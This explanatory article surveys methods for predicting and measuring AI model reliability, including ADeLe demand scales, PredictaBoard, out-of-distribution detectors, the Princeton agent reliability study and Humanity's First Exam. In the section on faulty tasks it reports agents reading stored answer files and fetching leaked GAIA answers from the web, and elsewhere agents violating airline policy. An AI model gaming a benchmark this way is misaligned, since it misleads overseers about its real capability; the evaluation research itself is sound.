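The mildest kind is a familiar task in new wording. The online shop's tests might include "Where is my parcel?", while a customer writes "app says delivered, nothing here". The task is the same, so this tests the assistant's robustness and isn't an out-of-distribution case. New wording can still cause failures, as its large effect on Llama 2's factual answers showed.

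A new task type is a bigger change. If the shop starts selling gift cards, customers will want refunds split between a gift card and a credit card. The tests contain plenty of refunds, but none split this way.

The biggest change is a new domain. A customer in Norway might ask about the import duty on a coat when none of the shop's tests involve customs law. Researchers usually simulate this by holding out a whole benchmark.

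All three are unfamiliar relative to the shop's tests, but they may be familiar to the model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out that the line between familiar and unfamiliar input is blurry for models trained on huge amounts of web text. The model behind the assistant was probably trained on a lot of text about import duty and may answer well, but the shop has no evidence that it does.

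### Why a good score may not carry over

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out how many tests it takes to guarantee a model's pass rate in several environments at once. An environment is a source of tasks, such as the customers of one country. If m environments have nothing in common, estimating every pass rate to within ε takes a number of tests at least proportional to m/ε². Ten unrelated countries therefore need about ten times as many tests as one. In the proof, the model's pass rate in each environment is a little above or below one half, as if decided by a separate coin toss, so results from nine countries give no information about the tenth.

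Fewer tests are enough if the environments overlap. Suppose 10% of requests at home are currency refunds and the rest are routine, while abroad 40% are currency refunds. The shop can test one mixture of requests and reweight the results for each market, provided that a refund abroad is much like a refund at home. Wu and colleagues show that the number of tests then needs to grow no faster than

(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²,

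where δ is the accepted chance that some estimate is off by more than ε, and V measures how badly a single mixture covers all the environments. To calculate V for a mixture, take each environment in turn, add up p²/q over the types of request, and subtract 1. Here p is a type's share in the environment and q is its share in the mixture. The largest result counts, and V is the lowest value that any mixture can achieve.

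For the shop's two markets, the best mixture is 75% routine requests and 25% refunds, which gives V = 0.12, so covering both markets is hardly more work than covering one. For ten countries with no requests in common, V is 9, so 1 + V is 10 and the saving disappears. Reweighting can't help with split refunds or import duty if the tests contain no such requests.

Proving that a model never fails is harder still, because all its errors may be on inputs nobody tested. Random samples easily miss rare failures, and Wu and colleagues prove that, for some broad classes of model, even cleverly chosen tests can't avoid this problem.

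These are worst-case results, and real language models are probably more regular than the models in the proofs. But a team can use that regularity only if it knows what links one task to another. ADeLe proposes difficulty as the link. If two tasks make the same demands, a model should be about equally likely to pass them, even if they come from different benchmarks.

### Rating the demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and understanding what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two are volume, which depends on how long the task would take a competent person, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the task is to have appeared online or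 in textbooks. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options.

Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 can answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study.

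GPT-4o assigned the levels, using a written description of each level with three examples. It rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings. To check these, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 items on each scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Raters who hadn't worked on the paper might agree less with GPT-4o.

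The link to human success rates is looser than the rule of thumb suggests. Zhou and colleagues mention, as a possible level 4 for understanding other minds, a puzzle in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the reader must say where Sally will look. Most schoolchildren get this right, far more than the one person in 1,000 that the rule implies. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to link such scales to human success rates more reliably. It takes questions with known human results and uses a language model to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each one correctly.

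The ratings also show that a benchmark's label can be misleading. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on nearly all the other scales. A team using it to test its assistant's logic could easily mistake a lack of knowledge for bad reasoning.

### Reading off an ability profile

To measure a language model's ability on one scale, ADeLe plots the model's success rate at each level of demand. At level 3, for example, it uses only items rated 3 or lower on every other scale, so that failures are less likely to come from a different demand. It then fits a falling S-shaped curve, similar to the one in the Rasch model. The language model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

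For knowledge of natural sciences, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability score of 4.3. It passed 62% of the items used to calculate that score. If the test had contained 500 copies of every level 5 item, its pass rate would have fallen below 40%, but its ability score would still have been 4.3. The score also doesn't depend on any other model's results, whereas Dynamic Boundary Evaluation needs a reference panel of models.

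Ability estimates above 5 are less certain because the battery has no separate levels beyond 5. To make the success curve fall, Zhou and colleagues add a made-up result of zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight. The estimate for a very strong model therefore depends heavily on that assumption.

The 18 abilities together form the model's profile. Zhou and colleagues illustrate how to use one with four abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The labels below are invented:

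| | Social understanding | Legal knowledge | Arithmetic | Spatial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

ADeLe predicts that the model will fail, because the task needs level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2. Its spare ability in arithmetic doesn't make up for that. If the task is the question about import duty, the profile also suggests giving the assistant the relevant customs rules, which would lower the demand for legal knowledge, perhaps to a level it can manage.

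### How accurate the predictions are

For more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each predictor takes a task's 18 demand levels and guessability figure and estimates the probability that the model will pass.

They compared it with two predictors that work from the question's text. One is a random forest that uses the average embedding of the question's words. The other is Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned (trained further) to predict whether the tested model will succeed.

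The researchers held back either a random tenth of the items at a time, whole tasks or whole benchmarks. The random tenth contains new questions from familiar tasks, which isn't quite the same as familiar questions in new wording. AUROC, another name for AUC, measures discrimination: here, the chance that a passed task gets a higher predicted probability than a failed one (0.5 for guessing). These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

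| AUROC | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual pass rates, here in percentage points:

| Calibration error | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
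| Embeddings | 3.2 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 4.3 | 7.5 | 12.1 |

On familiar tasks, a predictor based on demand levels separates successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned Llama model, but its performance drops much less on new benchmarks. Once GPT-4o had rated the items, training the predictor took about 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama.

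The comparison makes ADeLe look somewhat better than it is. Averaged word embeddings are a crude way to represent a question, and GPT-4o, which supplied the demand levels, is much better at interpreting text than an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Asking GPT-4o directly how likely a model is to answer each question correctly would show how much the scales themselves add.

A predictor can also reach an AUROC of 0.75 without being able to tell which tasks of a given type will fail. The shop's assistant passes 95% of 900 routine requests and 45% of 100 currency refunds. A predictor that gave every routine request the same high score and every refund the same low score would have an AUROC of exactly 0.75. ADeLe's 20 benchmarks vary a good deal in difficulty, so some of its predictor's discrimination probably comes from separating easy types of question from hard ones. Discrimination of that kind would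 be enough to decide whether the assistant should handle refunds at all, but not to choose which refunds to give it.

Zhou and colleagues also removed items that seemed ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, and any where two automatic graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. This makes the measurements cleaner. But customers often write ambiguous requests, and predictions for those may well be worse.

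### Newer models

The predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items. Because o1 passed 84% of the battery, the predictor had relatively few failures to learn from. Current models are much stronger and would leave even fewer. The researchers propose a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10, along with harder questions.

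*Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026. Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop the method, says in its summary *ADeLe* that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 version, where GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. AUROC isn't the share of correct predictions, so the two figures may measure different things. Always predicting that GPT-4o would pass would be correct for 71% of the items in the battery.

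Microsoft also says that GPT-5 shows gains over standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but gives no figures. The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, still offers the first version of the battery and shows profiles only for the original models. The evidence for using ADeLe on a model from late 2026 therefore comes from much weaker models.

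Other researchers have begun to reuse the scales. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes prompts by their 18 demand levels in a study of propensities, or what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares models' profiles with the demands of jobs. It warns that its tests are mostly text and include too few tasks involving images, long plans or tools. The tests also measure a model on its own, whereas a deployed agent may have a memory and tools that make up for its weaknesses. A support assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds would therefore need to be tested with those tools connected to get its profile.

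### Answering, refusing or passing to a person

A predicted pass probability becomes useful when it decides what happens to a request. Suppose the shop tries out a predictor on 1,000 past requests and sorts them by how likely the assistant was to succeed. The figures are invented:

| Predicted pass probability | Requests | Answered correctly | Error rate for this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
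| Above 95% | 600 | 582 | 3.0% |
| 80% to 95% | 200 | 180 | 4.8% |
| 50% to 80% | 120 | 78 | 8.7% |
| Below 50% | 80 | 24 | 13.6% |

If the shop accepts an error rate of up to 5%, the assistant can answer the 800 requests in the top two rows and pass the other 200 to staff, including 102 it would have answered correctly. With a limit of 10%, it could answer 920. The assistant can refuse when no one is available to take over or when the shop shouldn't answer the question at all.

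The shop's limit applies to the average error rate, so some groups of requests can exceed it. In the second row, 10% of answers are wrong, which is twice the limit. If those requests mostly involve large refunds, the shop should set a separate limit for them.

The shop could also set the threshold by cost. Suppose a wrong answer costs €40 on average and having staff handle a request costs €4. If p is the predicted chance that the assistant answers correctly, the assistant should answer when (1 − p) × 40 is less than 4, or when p is above 0.9. This works only if the predictor is well calibrated. If it predicts a 92% chance of success and the true chance is 80%, the expected cost of an error is €8 instead of €3.20, and passing the request to staff would have been cheaper.

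*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such rules. It scores a language model and a predictor together, by the share of questions the model can answer while its error rate stays within 5%, 10% or 20%. Scoring the predictor alone would reward a useless pairing, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

Under this measure, a less accurate model can score higher. Suppose one assistant gets 90% of requests right and nothing predicts its errors. With a 5% error limit, it can't safely answer any requests. Another assistant gets 80% right and fails only on currency refunds, which make up the other 20% of requests. It can decline those and answer the rest without a mistake.

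Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 models with 12 simple predictors of its success that used only the text of the question. They trained the predictors on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and tested them on the rest. Most predictors were little better than guessing, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs could answer a good share of questions under a 20% error limit, but that share dropped sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every pair below 5%.

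The predictors did even worse on the BBH reasoning tasks, which they weren't trained on. The pairs that did best on MMLU-Pro weren't the best on BBH, so a team can't assume that the predictor that works best on its current requests will also suit a new domain.

These results are weak, and demand levels might improve on them, since ADeLe's predictor discriminates much better on its own battery. But the AUROC figures aren't directly comparable, because the battery mixes many kinds of task and MMLU-Pro is a single benchmark. Calibration could also be a problem. The average error on new benchmarks is 3.7 points, nearly as large as a 5% error limit, and it could be larger or smaller among the most confident predictions, which matter most for the rule.

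### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A team can also check whether a request looks like anything it has tested. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model that summarises news articles and receives a recipe. A detector could flag the recipe as out of place, and the system could tell the user that it can't produce a summary.

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, developed a detector for language models that specialise in medicine. It uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a model's internal calculations. The researchers expected a medical model to tolerate more dropout on medical questions than on others. They measured this tolerance at several layers and combined the results.

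The detector uses conformal anomaly detection to decide how low a tolerance is suspicious. It compares each new input with a set of inputs known to be familiar. In the basic version, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of familiar inputs and k is how many of them look at least as strange as the new one. If a shop had 999 familiar requests and 19 looked at least as strange as a new request, the p-value would be 0.02, and a detector with a threshold of 0.05 would flag the request.

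The threshold keeps the detector from wrongly flagging more than about 5% of familiar requests, as long as those requests keep coming from the same source. It doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches, which depends on how well the tolerance score separates them from familiar ones. In the experiments with medical models, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues improved AUROC by 2% to 37% over earlier detectors.

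Even a 5% false alarm rate can create a lot of work. Suppose 200 of the shop's 10,000 requests are unfamiliar and the detector catches 160 of them. It could also flag 490 of the 9,800 familiar ones, so about three quarters of the flagged requests would be false alarms. Detection is probably harder for the shop's requests, which differ only gradually from one another, than for a field such as medicine, which has fairly clear borders.

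### When unfamiliarity and failure disagree

A model may succeed on an unfamiliar request. If all the shop's tests are in English and a customer asks in Portuguese where a parcel is, a detector may well flag the message, but a modern model can probably answer it. Conversely, a detector probably won't flag currency refund requests, although the assistant fails more than half of them.

Two results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. On new benchmarks, the predictor that used word embeddings had an AUROC of 0.480, so a question's topic didn't usefully predict whether a model would pass it. Pacchiardi and colleagues also examined the ten most surprising results for GPT-4o and its best predictor. The questions that GPT-4o unexpectedly failed were short, and many looked straightforward. Those it unexpectedly passed were very long, and many were about law or engineering. Ten questions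 can only illustrate the problem, but they all came from the same benchmark as the training questions, so unfamiliarity can't explain the mistakes.

The two signals can still overlap. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs to detect wrong answers. They treated each choice of the next word as a classification, the kind of task those methods were designed for, and report strong accuracy on reasoning problems. Their detector needs a sample of the model's output, so it can stop a wrong answer from reaching a customer but can't save the computation used to produce it.

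A shop would do best to have the assistant answer only requests that pass both checks. A pass probability can catch familiar requests that the assistant handles badly, and a detector can catch requests for which that probability is unreliable.

The shop can then use requests that go to staff as new tests, running the assistant on them without showing customers the result and comparing its answers with those of the staff. If it gets 38 of 40 split refunds right, its true pass rate could be between about 83% and 99%, which doesn't show that it meets a 5% error limit. If it gets 59 out of 59 right, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5% for similar split refunds.

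## The Princeton reliability study: measuring consistency, robustness and calibration

An agent's success rate doesn't show how much its results vary from run to run, or how it copes when conditions change. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured both separately for agents built on 15 language models. They borrowed their categories from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators expect equipment to behave the same way every time and to fail in ways engineers have foreseen. Their twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness, safety and predictability, which here means how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success.

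OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers ran them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions with short, exact answers, which an agent finds by browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to book, change or cancel flights, and an agent passes only if it leaves the airline's database in the correct state. The study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. By design, each agent attempted every task five times under ordinary conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data.

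### Consistency

If an agent passes a task in a share p̂ of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p̂ − 1)².

This is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half of them pass. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose the online shop's support assistant tries three refunds five times each:

| Refund | Passes | p̂ | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole order | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
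| Partial return | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Partial return with a discount code | 0 of 5 | 0 | 1 |

Its score is (1 + 0.04 + 1)/3 = 0.68. The discount-code refund gets full marks by design, even though the assistant never handles it correctly. The shop can send every refund with a discount code to its staff, but it can't tell in advance which partial returns will go wrong.

Real agents can also score well on consistency by failing repeatedly. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent passed 79.2% of the time and the least accurate, Claude 3 Haiku, passed 12.9%. Both had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the highest on the benchmark.

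Outcome consistency partly depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues wanted metrics that don't. If an agent's overall accuracy is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². For Claude 3 Haiku on GAIA, that minimum is 0.55, while an agent with 50% accuracy could score anything from 0 to 1. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, the agent with the lowest outcome consistency (0.55) has an accuracy of 50.3%. Comparisons are therefore fairest between agents of similar accuracy. The researchers found that small models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is that some small models fail more consistently.

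Using few runs also inflates the score. An agent with a 50% chance of passing every task should score 0, but luck makes some of its results lopsided, so it would score 0.20 on average with five runs and 0.33 with three. Some of the published τ-bench results seem to come from three runs instead of five. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page lists an accuracy of 60.3%, which matches 47 passes out of 78, or three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would total 130, and no whole number of passes out of 130 gives 60.3%.

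The first version of the study used a faulty formula that gave 0 to any task with mixed results, so a task that a model passed four times out of five scored the same as one it passed three times. The corrected scores for these tasks are 0.36 and 0.04. Four readers noticed the mistake. The corrected averages over the two benchmarks range from 0.55 to 0.87.

Agents can reach the same outcome by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues compared the actions in successful runs of the same task and found that agents chose similar types of action (scores of 0.77 to 0.90) but varied more in their order (0.58 to 0.78). This variation makes an agent's work harder to audit. It may be welcome in a brainstorming tool, and the researchers suggest leaving these scores out in such cases.

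The Princeton study also measured how much the cost, time and number of tool calls varied between runs. The resource consistency score is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the resources. A typical score of 0.70 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 36% of the mean, so a company would have trouble predicting what a single request will cost.

### Robustness

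All three robustness scores use the same formula:

min(accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, 1).

If the support assistant passes 80% of its tests normally and 68% when customers word their requests differently, its prompt robustness is 0.85. An agent that does better under the changed conditions gets 1.

For prompt robustness, GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. For fault robustness, the test software interfered with a random 20% of tool calls, mostly with timeouts and server errors. For environment robustness, the software renamed data fields and changed formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM.

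Agents had more trouble with rewording than with faults. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for fault robustness, and the exception, GPT-5.2, scored 0.62. Prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Rewording had less effect on τ-bench, perhaps because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, while a GAIA agent that misreads a question slightly may start an entirely different web search.

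However, the comparison between faults and rewording is uneven, because the rewording test changed every instruction but few tool calls failed for good. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent would receive an error from about 2% of its calls. A run with ten calls would have roughly a one in five chance of including such an error. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with a real outage.

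Some of the rewording may also have changed the task. The only filter the paper describes removed reworded versions shorter than ten characters. In one of the paper's examples, the rewording drops the detail that a passenger's three bags are checked, which could affect the fee. That example comes from a stronger rewording setting than the main experiment used, but if the main experiment had similar omissions, some of the apparent failures were sensible answers to a different request.

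Like any average, a robustness score can also hide changes that cancel out, so a team should compare results task by task as well.

### Calibration and discrimination

After each task, the researchers had the agent rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. Any customer can ask a model for such a rating. Better methods may exist, but many need access to the model's internal calculations or a set of labelled examples.

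The calibration score is 1 minus the calibration error. To compute it, the researchers sort results into ten equal ranges of confidence and compare the average confidence in each range with the actual success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) |y_b − c_b|.

Here N is the total number of results, n_b is the number in range b, y_b is their success rate and c_b is their average confidence.

The discrimination score is the AUROC, computed by pairing every success with every failure:

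AUROC = (H + T/2) / (S × F).

S and F are the numbers of successes and failures, H is the number of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, and T is the number of ties.

The Brier score combines the two. It compares the confidence c in each result with the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier = 1 − average of (c − y)².

The usual Brier score leaves out the "1 −", so lower is better. In this study, higher is better for every metric.

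An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still have no idea which of its answers are wrong. Suppose two assistants each handle 100 refunds and get 70 right. Assistant A always states 70% confidence, while assistant B distinguishes easier refunds from harder ones:

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Refunds | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| B | 90% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
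| B | 40% | 40 | 16 | 40% |

Both have a calibration score of 1, because their confidence matches their success rate in every row. But A's AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing, and B's is 0.79. If the shop wants staff to check doubtful refunds, they can use B's confidence to pick out 40 refunds that contain 24 of B's 30 mistakes. With A, they have to check every refund or none.

The Brier scores are closer, at 0.79 for A and 0.85 for B. Accuracy also affects this metric. An assistant that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence would score 0.95, well above B, even though its stated confidence would not help users tell which answers are wrong. This matters because Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score alone to represent predictability in their overall score. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a predictability of 0.84 on τ-bench, where the model's accuracy was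 79.5%. The model would have got the same score by stating 80% confidence after every task.

Calibration has improved considerably, from an average of 0.36 across both benchmarks for Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to 0.89 for GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The newer Claude models were especially well calibrated, although Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be underconfident on GAIA.

Discrimination has not improved as steadily. On GAIA, the most accurate agent had an AUROC of only 0.57, while Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate, had 0.73. On τ-bench, newer models generally did better than older ones, and Claude 3 Haiku's AUROC was 0.41, which means its confidence tended to be higher when it failed. Even there, keeping only the answers in which a model was most confident hardly raised its accuracy, except for a modest gain with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. A shop deciding which requests to send to staff would probably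 be unwise to rely on an agent's confidence without testing it first.

### Why safety is separate

GPT-4o also acted as a judge and looked through the records of the runs for broken rules, such as cancelling a booking without the customer's consent or refunding the wrong amount. The compliance score is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the violations that did occur, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The two combine into

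safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity).

Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of the overall average because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99, which would raise almost any average. They treat safety as a separate requirement, so that high scores on other measures can't make up for a decline in safety.

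The safety score is an average too, so it has the same problem. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25). A team has to look at the severe violations themselves to tell this agent from the catastrophic one.

On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Newer models broke far fewer rules. GPT-5.2 had no violations in 95% of tasks, compared with 36% for Claude 3 Haiku, according to Princeton's page on that model. These figures rely on the judge, which the researchers have not yet validated against human judgments. It may miss violations, as a judge in Im's study did, so the true violation rates could be higher.

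### How much reliability has improved

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Consistency in turn gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. These are the results for three of the models, averaged over both benchmarks:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 46.7% | 71.1% |
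| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Consistency, combined | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Robustness, combined | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. In this table, nearly all of the improvement from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 comes from the Brier score, and combined consistency is the same for both models.

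The improvement in reliability looks small partly because of the scale. Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.92 for robustness, so newer models had little room to do better. The shortfall from a perfect reliability score fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16, while the error rate fell by about two thirds, from 83% to 29%. Reliability still improved more slowly than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than it looks in the raw scores.

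### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

An earlier research team had found the errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original set lists wrong answer keys, contradictions with the airline's policy and ambiguous descriptions. If an answer key requires a refund that the policy forbids, an agent that follows the policy will fail every time.

Removing these tasks raised accuracy for all the models and improved predictability and safety for nearly all of them. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page, from an earlier round of the study, shows how that model did on the full set when it was set to reason at great length, and Princeton gives its results on the 26 sound tasks separately:

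| | All 50 tasks | 26 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The two accuracy figures imply that the model passed only about 34% of the time on the faulty tasks. Calibration improved because a wrong answer key makes an agent that solves the task correctly look overconfident. For example, the agent may report 95% confidence in a correct answer that the grader marks wrong.

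Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. That makes sense for consistency, since an agent that always fails a task because of a wrong answer key gets a perfect consistency score on it. A team that looked only at consistency could easily miss a broken test.

The problem with GAIA was that agents could find the answers. The software stored each correct answer in a file the agent could open, and some file paths revealed the benchmark's name. Agents often went straight to a website with a copy of the questions and answers. The researchers removed the answers from the files, hid the name and blocked common sites that host the benchmark. They also added a missing software component, without which agents had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

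### Would better models make the metrics redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy unless a model is at or near perfect accuracy. They accept that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, because a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always stating 100% confidence. But the best agent on GAIA still failed about a fifth of the time, and researchers keep introducing harder benchmarks. Below near-perfect accuracy, two models with the same accuracy can need very different treatment, depending on whether they fail the same tasks every time or different ones on each run.

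A stronger version of the objection is that unpredictable failures may not matter once they are rare enough. In *New Paper*, their essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list this among the reasons they could be wrong. They argue that an autonomous agent in a high-stakes setting would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before reliability stopped being a concern, and they don't expect agents based on language models to get there on their current path. A shop with 10,000 requests a month would see 100 mistakes a month at 99% accuracy, 10 a month at 99.9% and about one a year at 99.999%.

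The formulas partly support the objection. At 99% accuracy, outcome consistency can't be lower than 0.96, and an agent that always states 99% confidence has a Brier score of 0.99, so these two metrics would add little information beyond accuracy. Discrimination would still be useful, because the same agent's AUROC would be 0.50 and the shop couldn't find the agent's 100 mistakes without checking all 10,000 requests. Robustness would also be useful, since 99% accuracy on carefully written requests doesn't guarantee 99% on hurried ones.

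In the essay, the researchers also consider whether progress is slow in absolute terms. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. The researchers doubt this, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Other agents and newer models

The results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single version of the agent software, and a different set-up could have a different reliability profile. GPT-5.5's overall reliability was 0.89 on τ-bench but 0.79 on GAIA, so a model's reliability can vary considerably with the kind of work. The τ-bench scores are also imprecise because they are based on only 26 tasks. If an agent goes from passing one task every time to passing it three times out of five, its outcome consistency on the whole benchmark falls by 0.04.

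The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, to limit randomness. As they point out, this may make agents look more reliable than they would be in a product that uses a higher temperature to get better results. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so these ran at their default settings, which makes their consistency harder to compare with that of other models.

For the final version of the study, Rabanser and colleagues added four models released in 2026: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability rose a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's tracker has no results for models released after May 2026, so it can't show whether this pattern holds for later ones.

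Even a current score for the right model wouldn't be enough to approve a particular product. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the system's operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. The shop would therefore have to run these tests on its own assistant and repeat the relevant ones after a change such as a new payment tool. The minimum scores are a separate decision for the release gate.

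## Humanity's First Exam: unreliable answers to easy questions

Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark by Kelly and colleagues at Google, has 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. Its main score counts only the questions a model gets right every time, in every version, so it measures consistency and robustness together. The Princeton study measured them separately, on tasks where agents browse the web or change bookings. Humanity's First Exam uses single questions without tools, so that a failure comes from the model and not from a faulty search engine.

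### Writing and checking the questions

The researchers started from social media posts that showed new models making simple mistakes. They expanded these into 500 trial prompts, which they sorted into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or putting a list in order.

Humanity's First Exam uses new questions, called seeds, written for each skill. It includes a seed only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed it at least once in four tries. Each seed also had to be simple to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and easy enough that a failure would look absurd. This left 321 seeds.

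They then wrote four variants of each seed, changing the names, the order of the clauses or the picture. Each variant had to make at least one of seven models fail. For six seeds they couldn't find four such variants, so 315 families remained.

In one published family of prompts, every picture contains coloured lettering. In one prompt the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, in another the colours of all the vowels in a phrase, and in another the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. The researchers describe such changes as surface edits, but finding the second consonant takes an extra step, so the families test something a little broader than robustness to wording.

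Next, four people answered each seed with only pen and paper, and got 80.3% right. The researchers dropped the 64 families whose seed fewer than three people had solved. An audit then removed another 115 for faults such as ambiguous pictures, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. Finally, the researchers dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four prompts, 79 of them with images.

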